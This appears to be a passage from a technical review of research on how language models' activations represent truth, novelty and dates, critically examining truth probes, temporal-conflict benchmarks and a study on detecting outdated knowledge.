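A researcher might try to fix the problem by adding newly true claims to the probe's training set. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on 21 models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They treated a group of "neither" statements as true and counted how many real facts the model or probe then stopped accepting. The retraction rate is $|R|/|B|$, where $B$ is the set of true statements accepted at the start and $R$ is the subset rejected afterwards.

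Some of the added statements came from fiction, which models have probably seen in training ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"). Others were synthetic, with invented names whose letter patterns matched the real or fictional statements. This matching makes it less likely that spelling alone explains the results.

In the prompting version, the model saw 100 of the added statements and then had to say whether a real fact was true, false or neither. These are the median retraction rates:

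| Statements placed in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, spelled like real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, spelled like fiction | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional and true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

In the probing version, Dies and colleagues left the model unchanged and retrained a sAwMIL probe with the added statements labelled true. Retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word definitions.

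A prompt changes the model's activations, whereas retraining changes only the probe. A hundred sentences about nonexistent cities are also an unusual introduction to a geography question. The gap between the two versions therefore doesn't show that a model's internal states are steadier than its answers. For newly true claims, the probing result suggests that a researcher could label many unfamiliar statements as true without making the probe much less accurate on familiar facts. The test covered only real facts, so it doesn't suggest that the probe would classify other unfamiliar claims correctly. For example, a probe that learned to classify a claim placing Tarnwick in Leeds as true might do the same for a claim placing it in Bristol.

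### Unfamiliar wording

A model can also have the relevant information and still represent truth less clearly because a sentence is worded unusually. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, "Yoda" word order, negation and translation. It measured how unexpected each version was to the model by its perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big)$$

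where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $u_i$ after the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The study trained new probes on each altered dataset, so a low score suggests that the activations separate true from false statements poorly, not that the probe had learned only the original wording. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, and the scores fell as perplexity rose. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, though the slope ranged from $-0.07$ for Gemma-3 4B, which is almost flat, to $-1.53$ for Llama 3.1 70B. Scores fell about as steeply on questions the model had answered correctly.

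Perplexity is only part of the explanation, since translating statements into French and Spanish lowered the AUROC considerably but hardly raised perplexity. Negating statements changed neither measure, which suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements because of a flaw in the trained probes, not in the activations.

Sentences about recent events contain new names and combinations, so they should tend to have high perplexity, and that alone may make true and false versions harder to separate. But the altered statements concerned facts that the model could have learned, whereas it could not have learned the one about Tarnwick.

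In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to store a fact and how often they store it but fail to recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, chosen because they do not change. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer. To test recall, they asked about the fact in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Recall was much worse for obscure facts than for popular ones, although frontier models stored almost as many of the obscure ones. If truth probes have similar trouble, an uncertain score doesn't show that an event came after the training cutoff. The event could have happened a month before the cutoff and appeared in only a few articles, so that the model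 stored it but rarely recalls it.

### Probes for novelty

Activations do carry information about whether a model has encountered something before. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They found some features that were active mainly on names the model could recall facts about, and others that were active mainly on names it could not. They then tried the best "known" and "unknown" features on 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs:

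| Share of new songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| "Known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The features point the right way, but the "unknown" one missed between a quarter and a half of the new songs.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that a model's activations reflect how recently it was trained on a fact. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on facts about famous people, replacing each name with a random alias so the model could not use prior knowledge. Average activations lined up in order, from aliases the model had never seen, through those from early stages, to the most recent ones. A linear probe distinguished first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with about 90% accuracy, on aliases not used to train the probe. When they trained the model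 on an early stage again, the activations for that stage's aliases moved to the recent end of the order.

This ordering can't be a measure of truth, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues took the activations from questions, which are neither true nor false, and drew the facts in all six stages from the same database.

With real events, a probe can also pick up dates in the wording. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to separate questions about events before the training cutoff from questions about later ones. The probe was 98.2% accurate, but classifiers that used only the text of the questions reached 94.0% to 95.2%, because nearly every later question named a year. Kazei also warns that if a test combines easy questions from before the cutoff with later ones, a probe that seems to detect correct answers may only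 be detecting dates.

Models treat years after the training cutoff differently from earlier ones. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the year at which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". On average, that year was within about ten months of the cutoff. In OLMo2-7B, they changed the tense by swapping activations along a single direction at the year's last token. That direction concerns year words rather than events, and in early layers the swap also worked with four-digit numbers that were not dates. Stating a different current year in the prompt almost never moved the boundary. A sentence such as "Keir Starmer was the prime minister in August 2024" uses the past tense for a year that a model from 2023 treats as future, and this mismatch might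 affect its truth score.

The boundary is also gradual. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a strict cutoff of 1840. Histories compiled later became gradually harder for it to predict, and this began before 1840 because the court chronicles that dominate part of its training text end in 1820.

For a model with a December 2023 cutoff, truth probes and novelty probes should give different readings in August 2024:

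| Claim | True in August 2024? | Expected truth score | Expected novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak is the UK prime minister | No | High | Low |
| Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister | Yes | Low | Low |
| Tarnwick Robotics is in Leeds | Yes | Unsettled | High |
| Tarnwick Robotics is in Bristol | No | Unsettled | High |

A novelty probe could flag both Tarnwick claims as ones the truth score can't settle, but it couldn't identify the correct one. It would probably flag neither claim about the prime minister, because both names are familiar, even though the truth probe's scores for those claims are confident and wrong about the present. Detecting those errors would require a probe trained to find outdated facts.

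## Which version counts as current when the training text holds both?

When a fact changes before the training cutoff, the training text contains both the old answer and the new one, so a truth probe's score can't simply follow the text. For example, the training text of a model with a December 2023 cutoff includes some articles that call Liz Truss the UK prime minister and others that name Rishi Sunak.

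The evidence on facts whose old and new versions both appear in the training text comes from experiments on how models answer questions and how a date in the prompt changes their answers. None of these experiments used a truth probe to score the old and new claims, so any conclusion from them about truth directions is an inference.

### Averaging over the years

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) illustrated this problem in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* with the basketball player LeBron James. Some training documents may say he plays for the Cavaliers and others that he plays for the Lakers, and training usually ignores the date of each document. They expected this to cause "averaging", in which the model has low confidence in every correct answer.

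"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" tests recall of changing facts with 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, with the right answers for each year from 2010 to 2020. The researchers trained T5, a model with about 770 million parameters, on news from 2010 to 2018. One version saw only the text, while another saw a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each example. On queries about 2010 to 2018, the prefix slightly raised the score for word overlap with the right answer, from 28.1 to 29.6. The version without dates did worse on facts that lasted less than five years, and it often named whoever had been more prominent over the whole training period. Averaging over conflicting years can therefore look like a firm preference for the most prominent answer.

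Larger models also favour older answers. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) uses 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 has a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. Fine-tuning it on other questions with their 2022 answers improved its 2022 score by up to 62%, although no prompt mentioned a date. Fine-tuning it on 2010 answers raised its 2010 score to as much as 2.8 times the original. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the model the test answers. The model had probably already stored answers from many years, and fine-tuning changed which ones it gave.

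Older versions have an advantage partly because copies of them stay online. Cheng and colleagues found that FalconRW, a model trained on web text running to February 2023, best predicted Wikipedia pages as they stood around January 2020. Its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training text, so the model learned the older versions from copies on other sites.

### Newer answers that a model ranks second

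A wrong answer about a changed fact doesn't show whether the model lacks the newer answer. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for cases in which a model has stored the newer answer but ranks the older one higher, which they call parametric temporal conflict. Let $q$ be an undated question, such as "Who is the head of state of France?", and let $c$ be a date in the new holder's term. A conflict exists when

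$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q) \quad \text{and} \quad P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c)$$

In practice, they counted any case in which the newer name came out ahead in the dated question, by whatever margin. They ranked the two names by the average log-probability of their tokens, so that longer names would not be at a disadvantage:

$$s(a, x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(a_i \mid x, a_{<i})$$

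The benchmark contains 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It covers heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches who took over between 2010 and 2024. Automatic rules required the new term to start within 60 days of the old one ending, and the old holder to have served at least 180 days. The change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in France qualifies, but the change from Liz Truss to Rishi Sunak in Britain does not, because Truss served only about seven weeks. The team had not yet finished checking a sample of 200 records by hand.

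They tested four base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions: Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they kept only the records on which the newer name scored at least $-3$ in the dated question. A score of $-3$ corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token.

This is a lenient test of whether the model has stored the newer fact. Suppose a name has four tokens, and the model gives 1% to the first and 90% to each of the others, because the rest of a name is easy to complete. With these invented numbers,

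$$s = \frac{\ln 0.01 + 3\ln 0.9}{4} \approx -1.23$$

The name passes easily, though its overall probability is only 0.7%. Passing shows that the model treats the name as plausible, but not that it has learned who held the post.

The filter kept between 28% and 66% of the records, and 4.1% to 10.3% of those were conflicts. Heads of state had the highest conflict rate in every model. For the three larger models, conflicts were most common among changes from 2020 and 2021, which fits the idea that recent facts have had less time to accumulate in the training text. But the models differ in training data as well as size, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

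The rates for the whole benchmark are a reason for caution. All four models ranked the older name first on 53% to 54% of undated questions, close to what guessing would give. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a date moved the newer name into first place on 7.3% of the records. The published rates imply that it also moved the newer name out of first place on about 2.8%, even though the date was in that person's term. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, the two figures are 2.4% and about 1.9%, so some of its apparent conflicts may come mostly from rewording the question.

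### Changing the answer from outside and inside

Hossain and colleagues then tried several ways to make the newer name rank first. The last five columns give the share of conflicts in which each one succeeded.

| Model | Conflict rate | Date prefix | Request for current fact | Patching | Steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
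| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 8.5% | 79% | 15% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

The date prefix was a short phrase such as "In 2013:" before the undated question. Its success rate was 61% to 81%, but the study had selected these cases because a date in different wording ("As of 2013, who was...") already put the newer name first. The result mainly shows that adding a date often still works when the wording changes. Asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" worked much less often than giving a date. These models may not clearly represent which date counts as current, or they may just be bad at following instructions, which nobody had trained them to do.

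The team used activation patching to find which activations carry the effect of the date. They ran the dated question and saved one layer's activation at the last token. They then ran the undated question, replaced the activation at the same place with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers. Patching the most effective layer in each model changed the ranking in 72% to 85% of conflicts.

Patching had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers. It worked across broad bands nearer the output, such as layers 18 to 31 in Mistral, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. In the final layers, the next word depends directly on the last token's activation, so a patch there may only copy an answer that the dated run has already computed. The result therefore shows roughly by which layer the date has taken effect, but not where the model stores the two names.

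Steering adds one fixed vector to the activation, to see whether a single direction can have the same effect as a date. Hossain and colleagues averaged the change that adding a date makes at a layer:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_q\big[h(q,c) - h(q)\big], \qquad h'(q) = h(q) + \alpha\Delta$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the last token and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They averaged separately for each type of post. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length.

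Steering along the chosen direction succeeded in 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% for the random vectors. Most of that gap comes from the two Qwen models. The gap was only about five percentage points in Mistral and seven in Llama. When the vectors were built from some subjects and tested on others, steering succeeded in 32% to 54% of conflicts, but it also changed 15% to 22% of the answers in a control group without conflicts. Adding the same vector in an early layer, where patching had almost no effect, worked at least as well. The direction therefore has some influence, but these results don't identify a particular place where the model resolves the conflict.

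The results also depend on having the models rank two given names. When the models wrote their own answers, the date prefix produced the newer name in only 1% to 15% of cases. Often they didn't name anyone, and wrote, for example, that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the president. Like the ranking test, truth probes score claims that the model didn't write, so that test is probably the better guide to how probes might behave.

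### A failed conflict detector

All these success rates are for cases the researchers already knew to be conflicts. To find conflicts automatically, they trained a linear probe on the models' activations for undated questions. When no subject appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.47 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 0.66 for Mistral. An earlier test allowed records about the same subject in both sets and gave 0.60 to 0.69, so part of that score came from the overlap. At the main threshold, the probe caught only 3% to 23% of the conflicts.

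The test sets contained just 32 to 87 conflicts per model, so the estimates are imprecise. If many of those conflicts depend on small changes of wording, no detector could predict them well. Of the 1,287 records that were a conflict for at least one model, only six were a conflict for all four, so a shared list of risky facts wouldn't help much either. A linear probe at one layer and one token can also miss information elsewhere in the model. Facts that changed after the cutoff are a separate detection problem, because the model has no newer version stored.

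The study does not show how a truth direction treats the two versions. Its prompts were questions, which are neither true nor false, and $\Delta$ is the average effect of adding a date, which may be unrelated to truth. The co-occurrence account of Ravfogel and colleagues doesn't answer the question either, because it assumes that each subject has one correct attribute. If the direction tracks whether a claim appeared among other accurate sentences, "Sarkozy is the president of France" and "Hollande is the president of France" could both score high. If it tracks the model's preferred answer, only one would. Scoring both sentences for each record in the benchmark would help distinguish these possibilities.

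### Attention heads that respond to years

For a date to change an answer, the model has to combine it with the rest of the question. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, could do this. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for heads that matter for dated facts but not for timeless ones. They used prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" and estimated how much each connection $e$ inside the model contributed to the right answer $o_t$ for year $t$:

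$$S(e,t) = \log P(o_t \mid s,r,t) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o_t \mid s,r,t)$$

Here $s$ is the subject and $r$ is the relation. The researchers kept the connections with high scores and compared them with those needed for timeless facts, such as the number of sides of a triangle. A few attention heads appeared in almost all the networks for facts tied to a date and in none of the networks for timeless facts. Llama 2 7B had two of these "temporal heads", in layers 15 and 18, while Qwen 1.5 7B and Phi-3 Mini had one each.

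Disabling these heads lowered the average probability of the right answer for dated facts much more than for timeless ones:

| Model | Dated facts | Timeless facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% to 25.6% | 61.8% to 61.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 22.4% to 19.8% | 62.7% to 62.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.4% to 26.0% | 59.8% to 60.6% |

The heads clearly contribute, but most of the probability of the right answer remained without them, so they can't be the only way a date affects the answer. The network analysis also used few subjects, and the reduced networks only partly reproduced the full model's behaviour.

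The heads also appeared, though more weakly, when a prompt identified 2004 by the Summer Olympics in Athens instead of by its digits. In another test, Park and colleagues saved the output of the layer-18 head from prompts that Llama 2 answered correctly and added it while the model processed a prompt it had got wrong. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president in the year in question.

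An undated sentence contains no year for these heads to use. The model might then default to the most prominent version of the fact. This would fit the results of Dhingra and colleagues, but Park and colleagues did not test it.

Even when given a date, models often fail to match a fact to the right period, though they seem to have a rough sense of when it held. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,003 facts that had held for more than three years and ended before 2021. It checked, for instance, whether a model gave "Barack Obama" a higher probability as US president in 2011 than in 1998. The five best models favoured the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons. But each fact came with about 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, and the most reliable model got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts.

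### The date a model assumes

To label an undated, present-tense claim by what the model represents, a researcher would need to know the date that the model assumes.

van Adrichem and colleagues measured that date in two ways. One is the verb-tense task, whose boundary between "was" and "is" or "will" lay about ten months from the cutoff on average. The other, the direct task, asks for the current year, or has the model continue a text such as a story about the current year.

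The direct task gave much less consistent results before the models were fine-tuned on examples of instructions and answers. Across ten prompts, the base version of OLMo2-7B gave 2016 on average, and the smaller OLMo2-1B's answers varied widely around 2011. After fine-tuning, both models gave 2023 every time. When the researchers shifted all the years in the fine-tuning data by 200, OLMo2-1B gave 2223. The year a model states therefore depends heavily on its fine-tuning data, whereas the tense boundary forms earlier, during the main training.

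The models' factual answers suggest an earlier date than their use of tense does. The study asked the two OLMo2 models for the most recent holder or winner in 18 recurring cases, including the UK prime minister and the host of the Summer Olympics. The base versions gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time and a real but older answer 81% of the time, even though their tense boundaries were at 2023 and 2024. The tense boundary also didn't carry over to events. The models still favoured the past tense after phrases that named an event without its year, such as the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina (2026).

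Stating the date in the prompt often doesn't make these measures agree. van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B with the current year in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They then gave it each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. It repeated the stated year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its tense boundary matched that year only 1.7% of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

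Other models did better, but not consistently. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the year stated in the prompt, and its tense boundary matched that year in 53.3% of cases, the highest rate in the study. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also always gave the right year, but its boundary matched in only 1.1% of cases. A model that correctly reports the current year may therefore still process other sentences as though the year were earlier.

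### Dated and undated statements

These results affect how researchers should write statements for a truth probe, though this link is an inference. Suppose a probe gives "Liz Truss is the UK prime minister" a high score in a model with a December 2023 cutoff. The model may also have learned about Sunak, and the truth direction may favour an older version of the fact. Researchers could not conclude from this score alone that the model's knowledge ends in 2022, or from a low score for Sunak that the model lacks the newer fact.

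Putting the current date in the system prompt is unlikely to solve the problem. It may change the year the model states without changing which office-holder scores higher on the truth direction. If the fact changed after the cutoff, a date can't supply the new answer, so the model would need something like a retrieved document that contains it.

Adding a date to the statement settles its label, whatever year the model assumes. But the results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that a difference between the scores of the dated and undated versions could come from the change in wording.

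Four dated sentences can avoid this difficulty. Combine Nicolas Sarkozy and Hollande with 2010, when Sarkozy was president, and 2014, when Hollande was. Each name and each year then appears in one true and one false sentence, all worded in the same way. If $z$ is the probe's score before the logistic function, calculate

$$D = \big[z(\text{Sarkozy}, 2010) - z(\text{Sarkozy}, 2014)\big] - \big[z(\text{Hollande}, 2010) - z(\text{Hollande}, 2014)\big]$$

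If the probe only adds one amount for the name and another for the year, these amounts cancel and $D$ is zero. A positive $D$, averaged over many offices, would suggest that the probe is sensitive to who held each office in which year.

$D$ can be positive even if the probe misclassifies some of the sentences. With invented scores of 1.4 and 0.6 for Sarkozy and 0.9 and 1.8 for Hollande, $D = 0.8 - (-0.9) = 1.7$. All four scores are above zero, so the probe would label every sentence true, even though its scores change with the date in the right direction. Accuracy alone would suggest that the truth direction is insensitive to time. If $D$ is clearly positive, the researcher can then score the undated sentences to see which office-holder scores higher.

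## Can activations show that a stored fact has gone out of date?

Activations can help predict whether a fact has changed since a model's training cutoff, but they can't show that it has. The weights contain no information about later events, so a probe can only pick up signs that a change was likely, such as the type of post someone holds or the number of years since the cutoff.

The main evidence comes from one study, *The Geometry of Forgetting*, in which Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect whether a fact has changed since training, which they call temporal drift. The earlier example about the governor of Pennsylvania comes from the same study, which is also listed as *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. The study also applies two truth-probing methods to the same questions, so it is the closest thing to a direct test of how truth probes treat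 facts that changed after training. However, it does not report how those methods scored stale claims in particular, so that still has to be inferred.

### Sorting the answers

The dataset contains 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, with answers from Wikidata as it stood on 27 April 2026. Each question asks who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something in a given year from 2010 to 2026.

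As before, let $h(t)$ be the holder at time $t$ and $c$ the training cutoff. A question about year $t_q$ counts as drifted if $h(t_q)$ took up the post after $c$. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a cutoff of September 2022, "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" is drifted because Shapiro took over after that date, but the same question about 2021 is not. This is the rule the paper's appendix gives for assigning labels. The main text instead defines drift by whether the holder changed between the cutoff and April 2026, which would give both questions the same label.

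Elbadry and colleagues compared each model's answer with the full list of past and present holders and sorted the answers into five categories. The counts are for Llama-2.

| Category | Drifted? | Model's answer | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 | 279 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020, instead of Sharp | 130 |
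| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of PSG in 2026, instead of Luis Enrique | 190 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, instead of Shapiro | 165 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026, instead of Jelavić | 864 |

Stale claims belong under "obsolete-current", not "stale recall". There were few of them. The other five models produced between 19 and 81 each.

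Confabulations made up 52% to 86% of the classified answers to drifted questions, depending on the model. These answers give no evidence that the model had stored a fact that could go out of date. A question is labeled as drifted when its correct answer has changed, whether or not the model ever stored the old one.

The models also got most unchanged facts wrong. For Llama-2, another 1,611 wrong answers went into a sixth group, which Elbadry and colleagues used for training but did not analyse separately. Across the six models, only 8% to 24% of the classified answers about unchanged facts were right, which matters for interpreting the truth probes.

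### Training the drift probe

The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the first meaningful token of the model's answer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero. The team trained it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, so no fact appeared in both sets. They tried every layer and reported the best one. The top five layers in each model differed by at most 0.007 in AUROC, so picking the best can't have inflated the results much.

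A bigger problem was that a probe could do well just by detecting late years, because only questions about years after the cutoff can be drifted. Probes trained and tested on all years reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98. To address this, Elbadry and colleagues kept only questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the range to 0.83 to 0.95. The best layer also changed in five of the six models, by 23 layers in Gemma-2-9B.

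This control removes the easiest cue, but the year is still informative, because a post is more likely to have a new holder four years after the cutoff than one year after. The activation probably also contains the year. In a separate experiment, the team gave models the same question with two different years and copied activations from one run into the other. In the early layers, the answer depended on the activation at the year itself. In later layers, it depended on activations at other tokens, mainly the last token before the answer in four of the models.

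### Truth probes on the same questions

Elbadry and colleagues also tested several existing methods on the questions about later years. Two of them, CCS and SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell's classifier), did not separate drifted questions from the others much better than chance. Measures of the model's confidence in its output did no better, averaging 0.49 to 0.54.

| Model | Cutoff | Drift probe | SAPLMA | CCS | Perfect correctness score |
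|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Average | | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

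The low scores for SAPLMA and CCS appear to be good evidence that truth directions follow the training text. A truth probe can't distinguish a stale answer from one that is still right if it scores both equally high.

But a truth probe that followed the world perfectly would also have scored close to chance. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows why. Imagine a score that is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, judged by the facts in the year asked about. All the classified answers to drifted questions are wrong, so they all score 1. If the model answered a share $a$ of the unchanged questions correctly, those score 0, and the remaining $1-a$ tie with the drifted ones. Ties count as half, so

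$$\text{AUROC} = a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

For Llama-2, $a$ is 279 out of 2,020, or about 14%, which gives 0.57. The counts cover all years, but the tests cover only later ones, so the exact figures would differ somewhat. Still, a truth probe with complete knowledge of the present would score only about 0.58 on such a test, so the test can't show whether a probe has that knowledge.

Elbadry and colleagues suggest that CCS does slightly better than chance because the model holds both the old answer and partial evidence of the new one. But the model should have no evidence of changes after the cutoff unless its training text foreshadowed them. A score of 0.54 is also so close to chance that it hardly needs an explanation.

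Comparing the truth scores of each category would be more informative. If a truth direction tracks the training text, "obsolete-current" answers should score about as high as "stable-correct" ones, and well above confabulations. If it tracks current facts, they should score as low as confabulations. The study collected all three kinds of answers, so someone with the data could run this test without asking the models any new questions.

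### Is drift separate from correctness?

The study reports that the existing methods failed, and argues that any method based on the activation directions for correctness and uncertainty must miss drift, because drift has its own direction at right angles to both. It offers five tests as support.

One test compares the weights of the three probes. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The cosines between the drift, correctness and uncertainty probes were all at most 0.136 in absolute value. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in absolute value, so the largest value here is well above what chance would produce.

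Another test compares the probes' scores instead of their weights. The correlation between drift and correctness scores was between $-0.02$ and $-0.12$. These low values are weaker evidence than they seem that the two signals are separate, because even perfect probes would have produced weakly correlated scores. The published counts for all years imply label correlations of only $-0.08$ to $-0.24$, since the models also got most of the unchanged facts wrong.

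The team then removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and trained a new drift probe on what was left:

$$x_\perp = x - W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top x$$

The columns of $W$ are the two directions, and the formula subtracts the part of the activation $x$ that lies in the plane they span. Removing this part changed the drift probe's AUROC by at most 0.001. In a stricter test, the team trained a correctness probe, removed its direction, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until they had removed ten directions. Drift AUROC changed by less than 0.013. These results are the best evidence for independence, as they show that a probe can detect drift without the directions that best predict correctness.

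The last test used differences of means, the method behind many truth directions, and this time drift did overlap with the other properties. Its cosine was between $-0.15$ and $-0.45$ with correctness and between 0.09 and 0.60 with uncertainty, so moving from unchanged to drifted questions also meant moving partly towards wrong and uncertain answers. Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in the text and attribute it to shared features such as unfamiliar names, but in the caption to these numbers they call drift orthogonal "under either method". Because of the overlap, a mass-mean truth probe could be more sensitive to drift than SAPLMA was.

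One of the paper's figures is also hard to reconcile with the claim that correctness scores contain no information about drift. According to the caption, only drift carries the signal, but for Mistral at layer 6, the correctness score separated drifted questions from others with an AUROC of 0.71, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. In the main comparison, SAPLMA scored 0.47 on the same model.

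The difference probably comes from the choice of questions. In the figure, the drift probe scores 0.99, higher than both its controlled result (0.93) and its uncontrolled one (0.97), so the figure may include earlier years and facts from the probe's own training set. A correctness probe could then score higher by treating late years as a sign that an answer is likely to be wrong. It must have used a cue like this, because a perfect right-or-wrong score would reach only about 0.58 on Mistral. The 0.71 therefore isn't good evidence that truth probes detect outdated facts, but it does undercut the claim that they cannot detect drift "by construction".

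### The same questions put to models with different cutoffs

To rule out that the probe was responding to the question rather than the model, Elbadry and colleagues gave identical questions to two models with different cutoffs. They asked about posts whose holders had changed between the two dates, so the change was missing from the older model's training text but may have been in the newer model's. They scored each model with its own drift probe. Across twelve pairs of models, the older model got the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time.

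Each probe was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff, so the two could give opposite scores for the same words even if neither model had any information about the fact. Using the same questions for both models is therefore not enough to support the conclusion that the probe detects what each model knows.

A crude probe could score each question by subtracting the model's cutoff date, in years, from the year in the question. For a question about 2024, it would give Llama-2 a score of about 1.3 and Qwen-2.5, with its June 2024 cutoff, about $-0.5$. The older model would score higher on every question, including those about posts whose holder never changed. To rule out this explanation for a gap between the models, the comparison would need a second set of facts that stayed the same between the two cutoffs. If the gap were just as large for those facts, it would have nothing to do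 with change.

Real activations could support such a probe. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year at which a model switches from "was" to "is" or "will" depends on its training text. In OLMo2-1B, the switch came at 2021 after the first stage of training and at 2023 after the second, which used different text. The same year can therefore produce different activations in different models, depending on whether it falls in the past or the future for that model. A probe that uses this difference depends on the model's internal state, but it doesn't detect what the model has stored about Pennsylvania.

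The appendices don't specify whether the comparison between Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 uses only questions about years after both models' cutoffs, or whether it excludes facts that the probes were trained on. The number of questions suggests that it does neither. A held-out fifth of the dataset would contain about 700 questions, but the comparison used 985. Hundreds of those must come from facts in the probes' training data, unless the team used a different split that they don't describe. For such facts, a high score for one model and a low score for the other may only reproduce the training labels.

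Llama-2 has 956 more drifted questions than Qwen-2.5 in the whole dataset. This is close to the 985 in the comparison, so the team probably included every year, even those between the two models' cutoffs. A question about 2023 is after Llama-2's cutoff and before Qwen-2.5's, which makes it very easy to separate the two by year alone. The match is looser for some other pairs, so the inclusion of every year is only an inference.

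Comparisons within single models give better evidence. In both stale recall and anachronism, the model names a former holder, but the drift probe gave stale recalls positive average scores (1.0 to 4.1, before the logistic function) and anachronisms negative ones ($-2.1$ to $-5.7$). So the probe isn't just detecting that the model has named someone from the past, though it could still be detecting that coaches change more often than owners do.

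### Removing the direction barely changes the answers

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Elbadry and colleagues tested for this by removing a drift direction from the activations while each model answered. This changed none of Llama-2's 300 answers, and 4% to 9% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1 and Mistral.

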